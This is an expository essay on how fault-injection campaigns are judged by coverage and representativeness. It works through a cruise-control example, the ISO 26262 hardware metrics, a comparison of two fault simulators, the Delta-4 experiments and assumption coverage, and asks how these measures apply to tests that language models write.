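# Fault-injection coverage and representativeness as measures of language-model-written tests for AI systems

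## Fault injection, coverage and machine-written tests

Fault injection means deliberately introducing faults into a system to observe how it responds. Engineers began with hardware in the 1970s, shorting connections on circuit boards, and later found that software could imitate many of the same faults. They use the technique mainly on systems with built-in protection against faults, such as cars and satellites. Real faults are rare, so this protection may go unused for years, and engineers cannot judge it by watching normal operation.

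Engineers judge a fault-injection campaign by its representativeness and coverage. Representativeness is how closely the injected faults match the kind and frequency of faults that occur in service. Coverage is roughly the proportion of possible faults that the campaign or the system's protection accounts for, though the term has several exact definitions that give different numbers. Language models now write tests for ordinary software and for AI systems, and these existing measures seem suited to grading those tests.

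### From a stuck sensor to a speeding car

A car's cruise control is set to 100 km/h, and its speed sensor jams at a reading of 95. The controller opens the throttle to raise the speed. The reading stays at 95, so the controller opens the throttle further, and the car passes 100 and keeps accelerating.

A joint committee of computing specialists began work on a standard vocabulary for such events in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the 2004 version, which distinguishes faults, errors and failures, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. The jammed sensor is the fault, which causes the error. The error is the wrong speed in the controller's memory, a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. The failure is the car's excessive speed, which is visible from outside. The terms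 depend on where one draws the system's boundary, so a sensor's failure is a fault for the controller that relies on it.

The chain often stops early. While the car travels at exactly 95 km/h, the reading is correct and the fault is dormant. Activation turns a dormant fault into an active one, which produces an error. Even then, the driver may brake and switch off cruise control before the wrong value does any harm. A safety mechanism is a part of the system designed to break the chain. Here it could be a routine that compares the sensor with a second one on another wheel and switches off cruise control when the two readings differ by more than 10 km/h.

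To test that routine, an engineer first records a fault-free drive in a simulator, called a golden run. She then repeats the drive, holding the speed signal at 95 from the fortieth second onward. According to Natella (2011) in *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*, the run can end in a failure, with the fault still dormant, or with an error that has not yet become a failure. A run without a failure is therefore weak evidence that the protection works until someone has checked that the fault took effect.

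A test also needs an oracle, the rule or judge that decides what counts as a failure. For cruise control, the rule might be that the car fails if it goes more than 5 km/h above the set speed for two seconds. Avižienis and colleagues note that for physical faults engineers can take the expected result from a simulation or a reference unit, while for mistakes made in development they generally have to use the specification. A single oracle may miss many failures. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) gives the example of a cloud platform that returns "success" for a request to attach a storage volume although the volume is unusable. An oracle that checked only the reply would miss this failure.

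### Three things called coverage

A fault model describes the faults that engineers consider possible by type, place and time. The fault space is the set of all faults that the model allows. Suppose the model for the speed sensor lists ten types of fault, each of which may begin at any second of a ten-minute drive. The fault space then has 6,000 members, and a suite that injects 300 different ones has a fault-space coverage of 5%. If engineers count only the types, the same suite may reach 100%. Fault-space coverage therefore depends on how finely the model divides the possible faults. Faults that the model leaves out do not lower it, so engineers use a separate quantity, assumption coverage, for the probability that the model holds in the real system.

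Few real fault spaces are small enough to test exhaustively. Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015), in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, calculated the size of the fault space for a program that runs for one second on a simple one-gigahertz processor and uses one mebibyte of memory. Their fault model allows a single bit of memory to flip between any two processor cycles, as can happen when radiation strikes memory. Testing every combination of bit and cycle would take about 8.4 quadrillion runs, or 266 million years of processor time. Testers therefore sample the faults or group those that must have the same effect. For example, a bit flip has the same effect at any point between the program writing that bit and next reading it, so one experiment covers the whole interval.

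Diagnostic coverage is a different quantity, used in ISO 26262, the international standard for road vehicles. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) limits the standard to hazards from malfunctioning safety-related electrical and electronic systems. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* defines diagnostic coverage as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. For example, a speed sensor might fail 100 times in a billion hours of operation. In 60 of those cases it sticks at one value, in 30 it loses the signal, and in 10 the signal jumps suddenly. A check that looks only for missing or jumping signals will catch 40 of these failures, but it will miss the stuck sensor because a steady reading looks normal. Its diagnostic coverage is 40%, regardless of how many tests have been run.

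Software testers usually use "coverage" to mean code coverage, the share of a program's lines, or of its branches (the alternative paths at each decision), that a test suite executes. A suite could execute every line of the cruise controller without ever supplying a faulty sensor reading. Some testers extend the idea of coverage from code to behaviours.

Avižienis and colleagues define coverage broadly enough to include all of these, as "a measure of the representativeness of the situations" in which analysts examine a system, compared with those it will encounter in operation. Under the usual ways of calculating coverage and representativeness, the same suite can score high on one and low on the other, even though this definition makes them sound like one notion.

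### When the numbers disagree

Two invented test suites for the speed sensor show how. Suite A has eight tests, one for each type of sudden jump. Suite B has 100 tests, of which 65 hold the sensor at a value and 35 cut the signal. The table measures representativeness with a simple overlap score, calculated by taking the smaller of each fault type's share in the suite and its share in service, then adding these up.

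| | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Fault types exercised, out of ten | 8 (80%) | 2 (20%) |
| Overlap with faults in service | 10% | 90% |
| Injected faults that the cheap check catches | 8 of 8 (100%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |
| Share of faults in service that the check catches | 40% | 40% |

Suite A covers far more of the fault space than Suite B but would lead its owner to think the check perfect, while Suite B leaves out most of the fault space and still gives an estimate close to the true value. This happens because Natella defines the coverage of a protection as a sum weighted by probability: c = Σ h(f, a) · p(f, a). Here f is a fault, a is the sequence of inputs during the run, h is 1 if the system handles the fault and 0 if it does not, and p is the probability of that combination. If p is missing or wrong, the result reflects the suite's choice of tests rather than how well the car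 handles faults.

When all faults are equally likely, the weighted coverage formula reduces to 1 − F/N, where F is the number of failures in N injections. Schirmeier and colleagues argue that even this is unsound for comparing two programs, and propose comparing estimated failure counts instead. If 100 of a program's 1,000 possible bit flips cause a failure, coverage is 90%. Adding idle instructions that only double the fault space raises coverage to 95%, even though 100 flips still cause a failure.

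Schirmeier and colleagues consider representativeness irrelevant when looking for bugs in the protection but crucial when measuring how good the protection is. Natella wants it in both cases, since developers who chase unrealistic faults spend effort on dangers that will never arise. The two positions are closer than they look, because a weakness exposed by an unrealistic fault is real but may not be worth repairing.

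Representativeness is harder to achieve for software bugs than for sensor faults. The bugs that matter in service are the ones that testing missed, so a planted bug that every test catches represents them poorly. Natella checked this in more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems, using an established method that plants faults of types common in the field. Up to 72% of the planted faults were unrepresentative because the systems' test cases consistently caught them, so a fault of a realistic type can still be planted in an unrealistic place.

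### Tests that are faults, and tests that look for them

A language model can take part in all this in two quite different roles, and the word "test" hides the difference.

In one role, the generated test is itself the fault. The model writes an instruction such as "on a motorway, with cruise control on, hold the speed sensor at 95 km/h from the fortieth second", and a simulator runs it. This is fault injection in the ordinary sense, which Avižienis and colleagues describe as testing with faults or errors among the test inputs. The natural measures are representativeness (whether the fault could happen to a real car) and fault-space coverage (how many of the possible faults the model has tried).

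In the other role, the generated test is used to detect faults. The language model writes a short program that runs the cruise controller and raises an alarm if the car exceeds the set speed. To grade the test, someone else plants a fault in the controller and checks whether the alarm goes off. Representativeness then applies to the planted faults, which the model did not write, and the model's score is the share of those faults that its tests detect.

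Mutation testing is the established form of this second exercise. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the test suite on every mutant. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number made. No test can kill a mutant that behaves the same as the original, so *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) leaves such mutants out of the count.

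*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a function that checks dates and rejects a day in April if it is less than 1 or greater than 30. The mutant changes "less than 1" to "less than or equal to 1", so it wrongly rejects April 1. Only a test with day 1 can kill this mutant, because the two versions give the same result for every other day. The language model frequently left that test out. For another short programming problem, the generated tests executed every line and every branch but had a mutation score of 4%.

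De Rosa and colleagues distinguish mutation testing, which assesses a test suite, from fault injection, which studies the system and how a fault affects it. A mutant can therefore be useful without resembling any fault that occurs in service. For example, the first-of-April mutant exposes a gap in the tests whether or not a programmer would ever make that mistake.

Diagnostic coverage fits neither role as it stands, because it measures the protection and not the tests. The 40% in the sensor example describes the simple check, and a better or worse test suite would not change it. The formula can still be applied to a suite of tests that look for faults if the suite takes the detector's place. The score is then the share of the system's failure rate that the suite would catch. Calculating this score requires a rate for every type of fault. Manufacturers can estimate such rates for a sensor,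 but Avižienis and colleagues wrote that there was no accepted probabilistic basis for safety in the face of accidental development faults, which include software bugs. A mutation score avoids this difficulty by counting every mutant equally, which in effect assumes that all mutants matter equally.

### Why language models write tests, and why the tests need grading

Writing tests by hand is slow and error-prone, and a language model can produce thousands of them from the code alone. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) point out in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* that older generators mostly recorded what a program already did, whereas language models can sometimes infer what it was meant to do. Conventional fault injectors apply patterns from a catalogue that experts wrote by hand. De Rosa and colleagues use language models to generate faults that depend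 on the surrounding code and match no pattern in the catalogue.

Language models test ordinary behaviour more thoroughly than error handling, a gap that matters for safety. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 tests that four recent models wrote for 895 complex Java functions. Of these tests, 19.7% did not execute successfully. Those that did favoured ordinary inputs. They supplied a missing value in 34.8% of the cases where a function could receive one, and a negative number in 23.8%. The tests did worst on exception-handling blocks, which run when something has gone wrong, scoring 0.100 out of 1. These blocks are the nearest thing an ordinary program has to a safety mechanism. People who write tests show the same bias, but models can now reproduce it in large numbers of tests.

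It is less clear whether the usual measures reveal this. Zhao and colleagues collected over 100,000 tests from 11 models for 318 Java methods with known real bugs, and compared the tests' scores with the bugs they caught. When the models worked from corrected code, those whose tests had higher mutation scores also caught more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86, and the share of branches executed was an equally good predictor. These correlations are based on only 13 data points, one for each model configuration. Among test suites from the same model the correlation was weak, so the scores help in choosing a model but are little help in judging which of its suites to trust.

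When the models worked from code that still contained the bug, the link between code coverage and bug detection was weak in every case. The mutation score was of no use, because mutation testing starts from a suite that passes, and a test that exposes the bug fails. Part of the problem is that a model may mistake the bug for the intended behaviour. One model was given a faulty function that treated identical pieces of text as different because they were stored in different formats, and it wrote a test requiring them to be different. Similarly, a model working from the code of a faulty cruise controller could write a test that requires the car to exceed the speed limit.

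All these scores require a list of possible faults: sensor faults with their rates, alterations to a line of code, or bugs that developers have found and fixed. No such list exists for a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Its faults are unwanted behaviours that nobody has listed and whose frequency in service nobody has measured. Researchers can plant a known behaviour in a model, which they then call a model organism, and check whether generated tests find it. But we would still not know how well planted behaviours represent the ones that arise unplanned. This raises the question of whether representativeness and coverage can still be used to grade machine-written tests for learned models, and which parts of the two notions have to be given up.

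## How ISO 26262 scores protection against hardware faults

Electronic hardware comes closer than most systems to having a list of possible faults with a failure rate for each. ISO 26262 contains formulas that turn such a list into a percentage, which a manufacturer compares with a target. The formulas count only random hardware failures, which have causes such as ageing and radiation. These failures occur unpredictably but follow a probability distribution, so engineers can give them rates. Systematic failures come from human mistakes, such as a misread requirement. According to *Eda tools and methodologies for reliable nanoelectronic systems* (Augusto da Silva, 2022), manufacturers control these through the development process that the standard prescribes. ISO 26262 does not cover hardware that works as designed but performs poorly, which falls under ISO 21448 and, for AI, ISO/PAS 8800.

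The target depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least strict, to D. Engineers set the level by rating how badly a hazard could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how hard it would be for the driver to keep control. Unintended braking on a motorway rates high on all three and gets ASIL D. Augusto da Silva says cruise control often gets ASIL C.

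### Where ISO recommends fault injection

ISO recommends fault injection but allows other methods. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2018), which covers hardware, uses tables to rate methods for each ASIL. Two plus signs mean that a method is highly recommended, one means that it is recommended, and an "o" means that ISO takes no position. A manufacturer may replace even a highly recommended method with one the table does not list, but has to explain why the replacement meets the underlying requirement. ISO marked this part for revision in July 2024.

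How strongly ISO 26262 recommends fault injection depends on the stage of testing. For tests of single software units, it is recommended at ASIL A to C and highly recommended at D, according to a white paper reposted on the developer site CSDN. For tests of the combined units, it is highly recommended from ASIL C, according to the test-tool vendor Parasoft. For hardware, the conference slides *Functional safety verification for ISO 26262* list it as recommended at ASIL A and B. Engineers also have to show that the safety mechanisms work once hardware and software run together, and ISO strongly recommends fault injection for this too, as Piper, Winter and colleagues note in *On the Effective Use of Fault Injection for the Assessment of AUTOSAR*.

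Piper and colleagues complain that ISO gives very little guidance on how to design fault-injection experiments. AUTOSAR, a standard software architecture for cars, has a document on applicable faults, but they found its fault models very abstract because the models come directly from ISO 26262. For software tests, ISO's note refers to "arbitrary faults", and the examples quoted in Embitel's *The Many Facets of ISO 26262* include corrupted variables and altered code. This wording does not require the faults to be representative, which Schirmeier and colleagues consider irrelevant when the aim is to find bugs. Piper and colleagues found a bug by injecting faults into a commercial product that monitors whether tasks finish on time, and the supplier then fixed it.

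### Three formulas

Engineers measure failure rates in FIT, the number of failures in a billion hours of operation, and write a rate as λ. In this notation, diagnostic coverage is:

diagnostic coverage = λ detected or controlled by safety mechanisms / total λ

The single-point fault metric applies to the hardware as a whole. It measures how much of the failure rate cannot lead directly to a dangerous failure:

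single-point fault metric = 1 − Σ(λSPF + λR) / Σλ

λSPF is the rate of dangerous faults in places with no safety mechanism, and λR is the rate of those that get past a mechanism. Harmless faults count in the total but not in the numerator of the fraction, so they improve the score.

The latent-fault metric concerns faults that do damage only in combination with a second fault. If the routine that compares two speed sensors stops working, nobody notices until a sensor jams. The formula removes the single-point and residual rates from the total and asks how much of the rest stays hidden:

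latent-fault metric = 1 − Σλlatent / Σ(λ − λSPF − λR)

Augusto da Silva gives these minimum values, along with a limit on the rate of dangerous failures that remains after all protection:

| | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | none | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | none | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Remaining failure rate | none | under 100 FIT | under 100 FIT | under 10 FIT |

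He calls the targets mandatory above ASIL A, but ISO 26262 only recommends them for ASIL B. Its clauses on target values apply to "ASIL (B), C, and D", where the parentheses indicate a recommendation.

### The cost of a missing entry

A hypothetical chip that reads the speed sensor fails at 100 FIT. Corrupted memory accounts for 60 FIT, and an error-correcting code handles 99% of these faults. Wrong calculations account for another 30 FIT, and a self-test catches 90% of them. The last 10 FIT are harmless because they affect an output that nothing uses. The dangerous remainder is 0.6 + 3.0 = 3.6 FIT, so the single-point fault metric is 1 − 3.6/100 = 96.4%. This meets the target for ASIL B and falls just short of the target for ASIL C. The chip's diagnostic coverage is lower, at 86.4%, because no mechanism needs to detect the harmless faults.

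Suppose the chip's clock can also run slow, at a rate of 5 FIT, and no mechanism detects this. The true metric is then 1 − 8.6/105 = 91.8%. Engineers who never thought of a slow clock would still report 96.4%, and they could not find the omission from the calculation. Injecting faults drawn from the same list would not reveal it either, since the campaign would only confirm the 99% and the 90%.

Engineers often take a chip's total failure rate from experience with the technology and then divide it among the listed faults. In that case, the 100 FIT would already include the 5 FIT, but the result hardly changes. If the listed faults really account for only 95 FIT, in the same proportions, the true metric is 91.6%.

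Omissions from the list matter more when the target is higher. The example chip could have an unlisted, unprotected fault of about 7 FIT and still meet the ASIL B target. A chip with a reported score of 99.5% on a total of 100 FIT would miss the ASIL D target if the list omitted unprotected faults totaling slightly more than half a FIT.

The single-point fault metric can also rise without any improvement to the original chip, because its denominator includes faults in the protective circuits, which the calculation so far has left out. Suppose these circuits fail at 30 FIT, and a test at every start of the car finds all but 5 FIT of these faults. The latent-fault metric is then 1 − 5/(130 − 3.6) = 96.0%, well above every target. But adding the 30 FIT to the total also raises the single-point fault metric from 96.4% to 97.2%, which passes the target for ASIL C. Schirmeier and colleagues found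 the same effect when idle instructions enlarged a program's fault space.

This effect does not apply to the limit on the remaining failure rate, because that rate is a sum and not a ratio. Augusto da Silva calculates it by adding the single-point, residual and latent rates, a method he takes from IEC 61508, the standard ISO 26262 is derived from. In the example, the sum rises from 3.6 to 8.6 FIT when the protective circuits are included. However, the sum cannot reveal a missing fault either.

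### Where the fault list comes from

For a chip, engineers can derive much of the list of possible faults from the circuit design. Augusto da Silva describes a fault space with four types of fault at every input and output of every logic gate. In the two permanent types, the connection is stuck at 0 or stuck at 1. In the two transient types, a stored bit flips or a brief false pulse passes through the logic. A circuit fragment with ten such connections has 20 possible stuck-at faults. It has far more possible transient faults because each can occur at any moment of the run.

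Stuck-at faults are one kind of fault model, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 11* (2018), a guide for semiconductor makers, describes as an abstract representation of physical faults. Engineers choose the relevant fault models according to the chip's technology and circuit. They also keep a shorter list of failure modes, the ways a function can go wrong, such as corrupted data or a wrong sequence of instructions. They then work out which gates and memory cells could cause each failure mode and add up the failure rates.

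In one of Augusto da Silva's examples, the processor reads a corrupted value from its data memory. The memory has 131,072 cells with a combined failure rate of 3.715 FIT. An error-correcting code protects them with a claimed coverage of 99%, which leaves about 0.037 FIT. The 99% comes from ISO's guidance, which allows engineers to claim that figure for this kind of mechanism, rather than from a measurement on the chip. ISO classes the annex on evaluating diagnostic coverage as informative, and Part 5 warns against reading informative content as "complete or exhaustive".

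Part 11 of ISO 26262 sets the goal of having no gaps between the circuit and the listed failure modes. To support this, engineers must show that every failure mode belongs to some part of the chip and that every relevant part has at least one failure mode. This check would expose a clock with no listed failure modes, but it would miss the slow clock in the example if the list already had an entry for a clock that stops.

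ISO 26262 also reduces the score for known weaknesses. Suppose stuck-at faults cause 70% of a failure mode and short circuits cause 30%, and the safety mechanism catches 99% of the stuck-at faults but none of the short circuits. The manufacturer may claim only 70% × 99% = 69.3% coverage. But a manufacturer who left short circuits off the list would claim 99%, so the more careful analysis gets the lower score.

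The rates are also often uncertain. If engineers lack the data to divide a failure rate among the failure modes, ISO lets them divide it equally or use expert judgement. They then have to check how much the result depends on the division. In the example chip, this check would reveal that swapping the 60 and 30 FIT lowers the single-point fault metric to 93.7%, but it would still only move failure rates between entries on the list.

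ISO 26262 therefore treats the completeness of the fault list as something to argue for, but its formulas assume it and have no term for assumption coverage. Engineers can at least check a hardware fault list against the circuit design. A learned model's weights can also be listed, but engineers can rarely trace an unwanted behaviour to particular weights.

### Why engineers accept an agreed list

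ISO acknowledges that engineers typically cannot evaluate every possible physical fault individually, so they have no practical alternative to using a simplified list. Even that list can contain millions of faults for one chip, so engineers often have to sample from it, which raises questions of statistical confidence.

An agreed list also lets companies divide the work. A chip supplier often knows little about the car its chip will go into. If it calculates failure rates and coverage by the same conventions as other suppliers, the carmaker can combine their results and check the supplier's assumptions against the finished system. An error common to all the lists would go undetected, but the chips would still be comparable.

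Some safety mechanisms do not depend on a list of the processor's failure modes. In a lockstep design, two processors run the same program and a circuit compares their outputs at every cycle. The comparison catches a wrong output whatever caused it, so ISO does not ask for a detailed breakdown of the processor's failure modes. It does ask for one when the protection is a software self-test, because the test may catch some faults and miss others. Lockstep misses a failure if both processors fail in exactly the same way, because their outputs still agree. ISO (2018) describes this weakness in the standard's vocabulary.

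### Two simulators, two scores

People who agree on a list of fault types can still disagree about which faults exist in a given chip. In *A Unified Functional Safety EDA Framework for Accurate Diagnostic Coverage Estimation* (2024), Bhowmik, Babukutty and colleagues from Delft University of Technology and the chipmaker NXP compared two commercial fault simulators, Cadence's XFS and Synopsys's VC Z01X. They ran both on an adder, a counter, a small memory buffer with built-in protection, and AutoSoC, an open-source benchmark design for an automotive chip.

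After a golden run, both simulators inject faults one after another and monitor the chip's functional outputs and the alarms from its safety mechanisms. A fault counts as detected if it triggers an alarm, and as missed if it changes an output without triggering one. Bhowmik and colleagues calculate diagnostic coverage as the number of detected faults divided by the total number detected or missed. Unlike ISO's definition, this formula counts every fault equally, regardless of its failure rate.

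Faults that change neither group of signals are left out of this calculation, which makes the result sensitive to the test program. Suppose 80 of 100 faults trigger an alarm, 10 corrupt an output unnoticed and 10 do nothing. The coverage is 80/90, or 89%. A poorer test program that never used the part of the chip with the 10 dangerous faults would raise it to 100%. Augusto da Silva, Bagbaba and colleagues therefore call a fault with no observed effect a weak result in *Combining Fault Analysis Technologies for ISO26262 Functional Safety Verification* (2020). Engineers have to simulate it again with other inputs or prove that no input could give it an effect.

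Given the same stuck-at faults, the two simulators gave matching results on the adder and the counter but not on the buffer. Of the buffer's 422 faults, XFS classed 196 as detected and 84 as missed, while VC Z01X classed 168 as detected and 112 as missed. The researchers' formula gives a coverage of 70% for XFS and 60% for VC Z01X.

The cause was that the simulators model faults differently. One part of the buffer is duplicated so that comparing the copies can reveal an error in either. When the researchers injected a fault at an input of the second copy, XFS applied it to the wire leading there, which also feeds the first copy, whereas VC Z01X applied it only to the second copy. Either the wire or the input can be damaged, so Bhowmik and colleagues argue that a simulator should cover both faults.

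With all types of signal included, VC Z01X listed 1,408 stuck-at faults in the buffer and XFS listed only 706, mainly because VC Z01X can treat the same signal as both an input and a wire. But only XFS could inject transient faults on inputs and intermediate wires. The researchers therefore ran everything they could on VC Z01X, which was faster, and used XFS for the remaining transient faults.

| | XFS | VC Z01X | Combined |
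|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer: faults injected | 5,797 | 5,412 | 6,982 |
| Buffer: diagnostic coverage | 68.96% | 80.47% | 70.36% |
| AutoSoC: faults injected | 676,213 | 726,097 | 885,839 |
| AutoSoC: diagnostic coverage | 98.36% | 96.12% | 97.79% |

The buffer scored higher with VC Z01X than with the other simulator on the larger fault lists, but lower on the shared list of 422 faults. On AutoSoC the two scores differed by only 2.24 percentage points, but they fell on either side of 97%, the researchers' target for ASIL C, so the design would pass with one simulator and fail with the other. The researchers' targets for diagnostic coverage are the values Augusto da Silva lists for the single-point fault metric, so the comparison with an ASIL is only approximate.

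Bhowmik and colleagues describe the combined 97.79% as more accurate. It is based on the largest fault space, which required injecting 31% more faults than XFS alone. But the combined run first gave 95.88%, lower than either simulator's score, and rose above 97% only after the researchers reclassified some faults by hand. They had grounds for some of these changes. For example, the simulators had set aside some transient faults because a signal's value was unknown, and closer analysis showed that these counted as detected. Still, the manual changes moved the score almost as much as the choice of simulator did. The combined list also contains only stuck-at and transient faults, so none of the three scores would cover a short circuit between two wires.

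Tools do not always disagree this much. Augusto da Silva and colleagues compared a fault simulator with two other kinds of analysis tool on four designs. In the largest design, which had 153,454 stuck-at faults, their automatic comparison flagged only 263 for an engineer to review. However, all three tools came from Cadence. The test also compared how the tools classified individual faults, whereas much of the difference in the Delft study came from which faults each simulator could inject.

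## The Delta-4 experiments and what a measured coverage assumes

ISO 26262 lets chipmakers claim 99% coverage for an error-correcting code based on published guidance. Engineers can also measure coverage by injecting faults into the working machine and counting how many it tolerates. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) applies this approach to Delta-4, a fault-tolerant computer network that a European project developed for factories and businesses. The method treats coverage as a probability, which engineers estimate from a sample and report with a margin of error.

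### From injection to tolerance

Arlat and colleagues describe a campaign using four sets. F contains the faults to inject. A contains the activation data, the work the system does during the runs, which determines whether a fault is reached. R contains the readouts, and M contains the measures that engineers calculate from the other three. For the cruise control, F might hold the ways a speed sensor can fail, A a selection of drives, R the recorded speeds and alarms, and M the share of faults that the protection handles. Each run combines one fault with one workload and produces one readout.

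The readout places the run on a graph that starts at the injection. If the fault takes effect, the run moves on to "error", and the time this takes is the fault's dormancy. The system may then detect the error and tolerate it, meaning that correct service continues. It may also detect the error but still fail, or fail without detecting it. Runs in which service continues although the system never detected the error are hard to interpret, because an unobserved mechanism may have removed the error, or the error may remain and cause a failure after the recording stops. Arlat and colleagues suggest counting such runs as failures to get a cautious estimate.

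The researchers leave out runs in which the fault stays dormant. If half the faults in a campaign stayed dormant and the system tolerated 85% of the rest, counting the dormant ones as successes would raise its apparent coverage to 92.5%.

The estimate of coverage is then N/n, where n is the number of runs that count and N is the number of those in which the system did what it should. Short runs make detection look worse than it is, because a run counts as a miss even if the system would have detected the error a minute after the recording stopped.

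### What the campaign found

The test network had four nodes, each consisting of a host computer and a controller that connected it to the network. When a controller developed a fault, its self-checking circuits were supposed to take the node off the network. The communication protocol then had to keep the other three nodes working together, delivering each message to all of them or none, and in the same order at every node.

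Arlat and colleagues injected faults into 86 chips of one controller by forcing up to three pins at a time to 0 or 1. Most of the faults were intermittent, because the researchers considered this kind the most likely, and the rest were transient or permanent. During the runs, the nodes exchanged two types of traffic in various patterns. An automatic test bed carried out almost 20,000 runs of about five minutes each, about 69 days of machine time, and restarted crashed nodes between runs. Current sensors at the injection points showed that 93% of the faults took effect.

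The table shows the results for two controller designs and three versions of the protocol, as shares of the runs in which the fault took effect.

| | Tolerated | One healthy node lost | Two lost | Three lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited self-checking, protocol 2 | 85.02% | 8.73% | 2.80% | 3.45% |
| Limited self-checking, protocol 2.3 | 90.32% | 7.79% | 1.05% | 0.84% |
| Duplicated controller, protocol 2.5 | 99.55% | 0.32% | 0.00% | 0.12% |

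The researchers made the first improvement by using the injection results to debug the protocol. They attribute the second mainly to the duplicated hardware, because protocol 2.5 made no significant difference on the older controller. The best configuration failed to tolerate 18 faults in 4,019 runs, which puts its coverage between 99.34% and 99.70% at 95% confidence.

A few tenths of a percentage point matter here because, as Arlat points out in *Dependable Computing and Assessment of Dependability*, extra components make faults more frequent, so redundancy helps only if far fewer errors turn into failures. Between them, two computers that back each other up will break down twice as often as one. If coverage is c, a share 1 − c of those breakdowns brings down the pair, so the pair can last at most 1/(2(1 − c)) times as long as a single computer, however quick the repairs. This limit is 50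 times as long at 99% coverage and 500 times at 99.9%.

Arlat and colleagues made a similar calculation for Delta-4. They predicted that if the network could survive losing two nodes at once, it would run about 2,000 times as long as a single node before its first failure. Given the margin of error in the measured coverage, the figure could be between 800 and 4,000. The range is wide because the prediction depends mostly on the runs in which all three healthy nodes dropped out, and there were only about five.

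### Sampling faults as they occur

Unless the runs resemble operation, N/n does not estimate the coverage that users will experience. To keep bias low, Arlat and colleagues recommend drawing the faults and workloads at random from those expected in service. The sample is exactly representative if each combination of fault f and workload a enters it with its real probability p(f, a). The expected value of N/n is then Σ h(f, a) · p(f, a), which is Natella's definition of coverage.

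Suppose a controller handles 99% of brief disturbances and 90% of permanent faults. A campaign injects 500 of each, and the controller handles 495 + 450 = 945 of the 1,000, so the measured coverage is 94.5%. In a factory where nine in ten faults are brief disturbances, the true coverage is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 90% = 98.1%. In a factory where nine in ten are permanent, it is 90.9%. The measured coverage is 3.6 percentage points too low for the first factory and 3.6 points too high for the second, and the campaign's results alone can't show whether it is too low or too high for a given factory.

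Many campaigns give every fault the same chance of selection because nobody knows the real frequencies. *Development of a Fault Injection-Based Dependability Assessment Methodology for Digital I&C Systems* (2012), which University of Virginia engineers wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, suggests that this usually makes the coverage estimate too low. Designers put most of their effort into the most common faults, so a campaign that over-represents rare faults will find more misses than users would. But the engineers knew of no study that had checked this on real systems.

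When the frequencies are known, engineers can correct the estimate without new runs by calculating coverage separately for each class of fault and weighting the results, as in the factory example. Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999), in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, studied how to put confidence limits on estimates from samples divided in this way. A recent method for neural networks, *TreeFI* (2026), groups the values that pass between a network's layers into intervals and weights each interval by how often it occurs in a fault-free run. On an image classifier small enough to inject every possible fault, its estimates were within the 1% target and closer to the true values than those of ordinary statistical sampling.

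*TreeFI* can obtain its weights by running the network, because they describe ordinary values. Fault frequencies are harder to find. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission report calls it a misconception that fault injection estimates failure rates, which come largely from field data. The Delta-4 campaign had only a rough substitute for such data, its preference for intermittent faults. Arlat and colleagues left weighting by operational fault rates for further work, so their 99.55% is the coverage of the mixture of faults they chose to inject.

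The same problem arises when a language model writes the faults. A thousand faults written on request do not come from a known distribution, so the share a system handles is not yet an estimate of its coverage in service. Someone would first have to sort the faults into classes and find out how often each class occurs in use.

### How many runs a claim needs

If a system's true coverage is c, the chance that it handles all of n independent faults is cⁿ. For c = 0.99 and n = 299, this is 4.95%. A system with less than 99% coverage would therefore have less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 runs without a miss, so a clean record supports a claim of at least 99% coverage at 95% confidence. For a confidence level γ, the number of runs needed is:

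n = ln(1 − γ) / ln(c)

A claim of 99.9% coverage needs 2,995 runs without a miss, and a claim of 99.99% needs 29,956, which would take 104 days at Delta-4's five minutes per run. A single miss raises the number needed for the 99% claim from 299 to 473. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission report also gives a rule of thumb of at least 1,000 runs for 99.9%, but 1,000 runs without a miss give only 63% confidence in that figure.

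The formula assumes that the runs are independent draws from the faults expected in service. If a test generator produces 299 slight variations on one jammed sensor, the runs may provide little more evidence than a single run would.

### Faults outside the model

Even a perfect sample can include only faults that the fault model allows. David Powell, a member of the Delta-4 team, introduced assumption coverage in 1992 to deal with this limit. Freiling and Armknecht give his definition in *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage* as the probability that a component's assumed behaviour holds in practice, given that the component has failed. Powell (2004) applies the idea to the assumptions behind a whole system in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*.

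Let S mean that the system has the desired property and X that the assumptions hold. The probability of S then has two parts:

Pr(S) = Pr(S | X) · Pr(X) + Pr(S | not X) · Pr(not X)

The last term, which Powell writes as ε, cannot be negative. It follows that:

Pr(S) ≥ Pr(S | X) · Pr(X)

Suppose a campaign supports 99% coverage for faults in the model, but one in five faults in service is of a kind the model leaves out. The system is then guaranteed to handle only 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792 of the faults in service. It might handle all of the faults outside the model or none of them, so the true probability that it handles the next fault lies between 0.792 and 0.992. Powell describes assumption coverage, here 0.80, as an upper limit on dependability, which is right if the system gets no credit for handling faults outside the model.

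More injections from the same model affect only the first factor. Ten times as many runs, again without a miss, would support 99.9% instead of 99%. The product would then rise from 0.792 to 0.799, and no number of runs could raise it above 0.80. Extending the model to cover half of the missing faults would raise the product to 0.891, if the system handled the new faults as well as the old ones.

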